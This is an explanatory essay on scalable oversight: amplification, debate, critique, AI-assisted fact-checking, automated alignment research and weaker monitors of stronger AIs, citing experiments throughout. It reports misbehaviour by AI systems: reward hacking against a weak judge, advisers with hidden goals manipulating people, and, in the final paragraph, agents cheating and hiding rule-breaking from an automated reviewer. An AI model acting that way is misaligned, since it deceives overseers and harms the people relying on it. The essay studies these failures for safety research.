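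Two weeks later, the heads of the companies joined the argument. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026), Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

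The distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for a government that asks AI to draft a tax law, predict its effects and answer the public's objections. Although each of these is a task, a minister who delegates all three may only have to sign the law.

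## Could amplified people supervise machines more capable than themselves?

A minister who signs a tax law that an AI drafted supervises the AI only if she can tell whether the law is good. AI tools can help somewhat. In recent experiments, people judged some questions better with AI help, and occasionally a person and an AI together did better than the AI alone. But the gains were mostly small, and some kinds of help made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Nobody has tried these methods on a machine far more capable than its supervisors.

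The answer matters both to people who want to build superintelligence and to people who would rather rely on amplified humans. Developers can reward good work in training only where someone can recognise it, so superintelligence becomes less dangerous to build if AI help lets people judge work they could not do themselves. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that give people this ability. Without the ability, amplification offers little protection, because people who can't check their tools have to trust the output.

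### Splitting hard questions into easier ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how iterated amplification would work. One of their examples is a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. No single person can assess everything that matters, and waiting ten years to see how a design performs is too slow a way to train an AI. They propose a cycle instead:

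1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design costs, whom it serves and what could go wrong.
2. Copies of an AI answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers into one.
3. Developers train the AI to give the combined answer directly, without the steps in between.
4. Copies of the improved AI become the assistants, and the person takes on harder questions.

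At first the AI answers at random, so the person does all the work and the AI learns only her simplest answers. In each later round, the person working with several copies of the AI is slightly more capable than one copy alone, and the AI learns to match that combination. If every question splits into five, ten rounds correspond to a tree with nearly ten million small questions at the bottom. The person also decides how to weigh cost against convenience, so the AI is supposed to learn both what she wants and how to achieve it.

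The method assumes that hard questions break into parts, and that a person coordinating several copies of the AI can outperform a single copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the division needn't be efficient, because even a 10% improvement gives the AI something to learn from. They tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a simple program split the questions in place of a person, so the experiments can't show whether people could divide up real problems.

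Mistakes can also multiply when larger answers are built from smaller ones. Suppose each answer depends on three smaller ones and is right only if all three are. If the AI gets 99% of the simplest questions right, it gets 97% right one level up, 91% at the next and 76% at the one after that. A person can catch some of these errors by noticing that two smaller answers conflict, but this check misses errors that cause no conflict.

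Some questions still require difficult judgement after being split into smaller ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a more advanced model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this even when they understand the experiment perfectly.

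### Debate and critique

In a second proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AIs see a question and state their answers, then take turns making statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. Each AI tries only to win, so the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose a company's accounts have 10,000 entries, and one AI says they are honest while the other says they hide a loss. The judge can't read every entry, but the second AI can point to a single invoice that the company counted twice, and the judge can check it. If the first AI expects its opponent to find the invoice, it does better to tell the truth from the start.

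However, refuting a lie may take far more work than telling one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original theory let the honest side use a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed rules under which the honest side can always win with a number of steps that grows polynomially, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, exponential growth could mean 2^50 steps, about a quadrillion, while polynomial growth could mean 50^3, or 125,000. Their proof assumes a judge who reliably gets the final small step right.

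With critique, one AI looks for faults in another's work and a person decides which are real. This assumes that checking work is easier than producing it, which is true of a Sudoku puzzle but less clearly of a tax law whose effects take years to appear. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that where checking an answer is harder than inventing a plausible one, using larger or more varied AI judges doesn't make the judging trustworthy. It recommends that a judge work out its own answer before using the one it is assessing.

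### Experiments with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two turns had not made judges significantly more accurate on questions about a text. In its own experiment, judges were more accurate with longer debates than with a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges could not see. These judges lacked information that the debaters had, which is different from being less intelligent than the debaters.

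Two newer studies asked people about facts instead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people for a set of experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. In both studies, other participants heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

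| Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, COVID-19 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, little-known developments | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, little-known developments | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence, little-known developments | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies, while a single adviser did not. But the judges in the second study chose between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%. The main debate group started at 41%, because the researchers had arranged for about half of all participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. If these judges had dropped their first answers and guessed, their score would have risen to 50%. Only the last seven or eight points of their gain therefore suggest that they followed the better argument, and they were still wrong more than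 four times in ten.

Carro and colleagues got more accurate judgements from the same debates by combining judges' votes, but letting the judges discuss the question first didn't help. Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A developer could act on those judgements and look more closely at the rest, although the confident judgements would exclude most of the cases where people need help.

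Relying on one adviser may become more dangerous as the adviser becomes more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Opus 4.5 had no special training in winning debates, so these experiments also can't show the effect of using two AIs that had practised persuading people.

Companies would like to use AI judges, which are much cheaper than people. In the Carro experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Debate therefore won't necessarily help AI judges just because it helps human ones.

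### Evidence helps more than verdicts

The nonprofits Forethought and the Future of Life Foundation are interested in AI tools that would help people reason better in general, such as fact-checking aids and forecasting assistants. A fact-checking aid could help both the public and the people who supervise AI.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested dividing fact-checking between an AI and people. The AI searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

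The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. When they saw only the search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Combining the AI with people who had this evidence raised the overall score to 91.3%. The combination did better than either alone, which is rare when the AI outperforms the people. This result depended on the AI's confidence being a good guide to which sentences it might have misjudged.

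The aid stopped helping as people became more practised. In a later round, individual raters working without it scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Events eventually settle most of the questions a forecasting assistant answers, which gives it one advantage over a fact-checker. Someone who uses the assistant to predict inflation can compare its forecasts with the actual rates and learn when to trust it. Checking forecasts against outcomes is much less useful for predicting whether a new superintelligence will turn against its makers, because people may not survive a wrong forecast.

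Fact-checking might also be unusually easy to help people with. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to supervising AI, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and Claude made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

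None of the methods Shi and colleagues tried captured much of that advantage. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 37% of the time, but groups who saw its three best answers were right only 21% of the time. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the task was divided into parts and another model suggested answers. In one of these tests, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. Automatic rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's did slightly worse on average than always using the answers of whichever was more accurate overall. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between people with and without help are observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference.

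OpenAI's CriticGPT had shown the same difficulty in 2024. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it could not outperform the critic alone.

### Training against a weaker judge

Even an accurate judge can become unreliable once a model trains on its ratings, because the model learns which mistakes the judge misses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) measured this using mathematics problems with known answers. One AI wrote solutions, and a weaker AI that never saw the right answers decided whether to reward each solution. As training went on, the first AI earned more reward while getting fewer problems right.

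In the debate version, the stronger model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Its accuracy also lasted, which was the more important gain because developers in real use would have no answer key for working out when to stop training.

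But debate worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. The limit kept the contest fair in mathematics, but a critic might need more than 150 words to explain a subtle flaw in a law or a safety study. The experiment also used no human judges, who have different weaknesses.

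Debate seems to help a weak judge only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). The same paper cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which compared four oversight games and found that oversight succeeded less often in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that as of October 2026 there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in its products.

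### Asking AI to solve alignment

AI could also help by doing the alignment research itself, leaving people to judge the results. This works best where researchers can measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this work to teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to make a small open model less prone to one of ten failures, such as flattery, deception or giving in to users who try to trick it into causing harm. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and checked the score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

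The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed one. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so it is affordable to run many attempts.

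Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Humans contributed mainly by choosing the metric, and much of alignment research has no such metric.

AI is worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers score proposals written by an AI, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then score the proposals again. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and one proposal scored clearly higher. Claude Fable 5, the best model, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

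With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched their colleagues' only about 53% of the time. If experts disagree this much, their ratings are a weak basis for training an AI to do better.

The weakness also appears outside safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that scientists in the same fields later published. The AI was better at finding the general directions people pursued than at turning them into specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI expected its proposals to be less successful.

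Bowkis and colleagues argue that these gaps could be catastrophic even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that alignment researchers can't rely on failed experiments to correct them the way other scientists can. Also, training automated researchers on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Large amounts of evidence may also be less reassuring than they seem. Suppose each of ten safety studies has a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if half of each study's risk comes from an assumption they all share, the chance is at least one in ten. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and reading more of them would not help a reviewer who holds the same assumptions.

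### Who checks the amplifier?

All these methods need a trustworthy helper, usually an AI. A misaligned helper could hide faults in the system it is checking, steer a debate towards the wrong issue or choose misleading evidence. People who need its help probably couldn't detect this reliably.

One plan is to start with an AI weak enough for people to check, have it help them check a slightly stronger one, and continue from there. Bowkis and colleagues describe such a chain, in which each generation helps establish whether the next is safe. If each check were 95% reliable, and one failure invalidated every later check, a chain of ten checks would succeed only about 60% of the time.

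A less capable AI can sometimes help people supervise a more capable one. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund with high fees. Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time. When a weaker AI read the conversation and privately warned people about manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4%. The warnings also made people follow honest advisers less often, by 8.6 percentage points.

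People can more easily test and understand a weaker helper, which makes it a better candidate for trust. But the helper's task was easier here than it would be with a superintelligence, because the adviser was only moderately stronger and nobody had trained it to get past the warnings. A much more capable adviser might manipulate people in ways that neither they nor the helper recognised.

People need to trust the helper less when they can check the evidence themselves. The fact-checkers, for example, could trace a quotation to its web page and decide whether it supported the sentence. They still had to read and reason well without the AI's verdict, so supervision depends partly on people keeping those skills. Supervision also becomes harder as the evidence gets more technical, until people need another AI to explain it.

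The automated alignment researchers show how quickly the problem arises. Before an agent could try a method, an automated reviewer had to approve its code, and the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide rule-breaking from the reviewer. They excluded those runs but had no independent way to count the cheating they missed.
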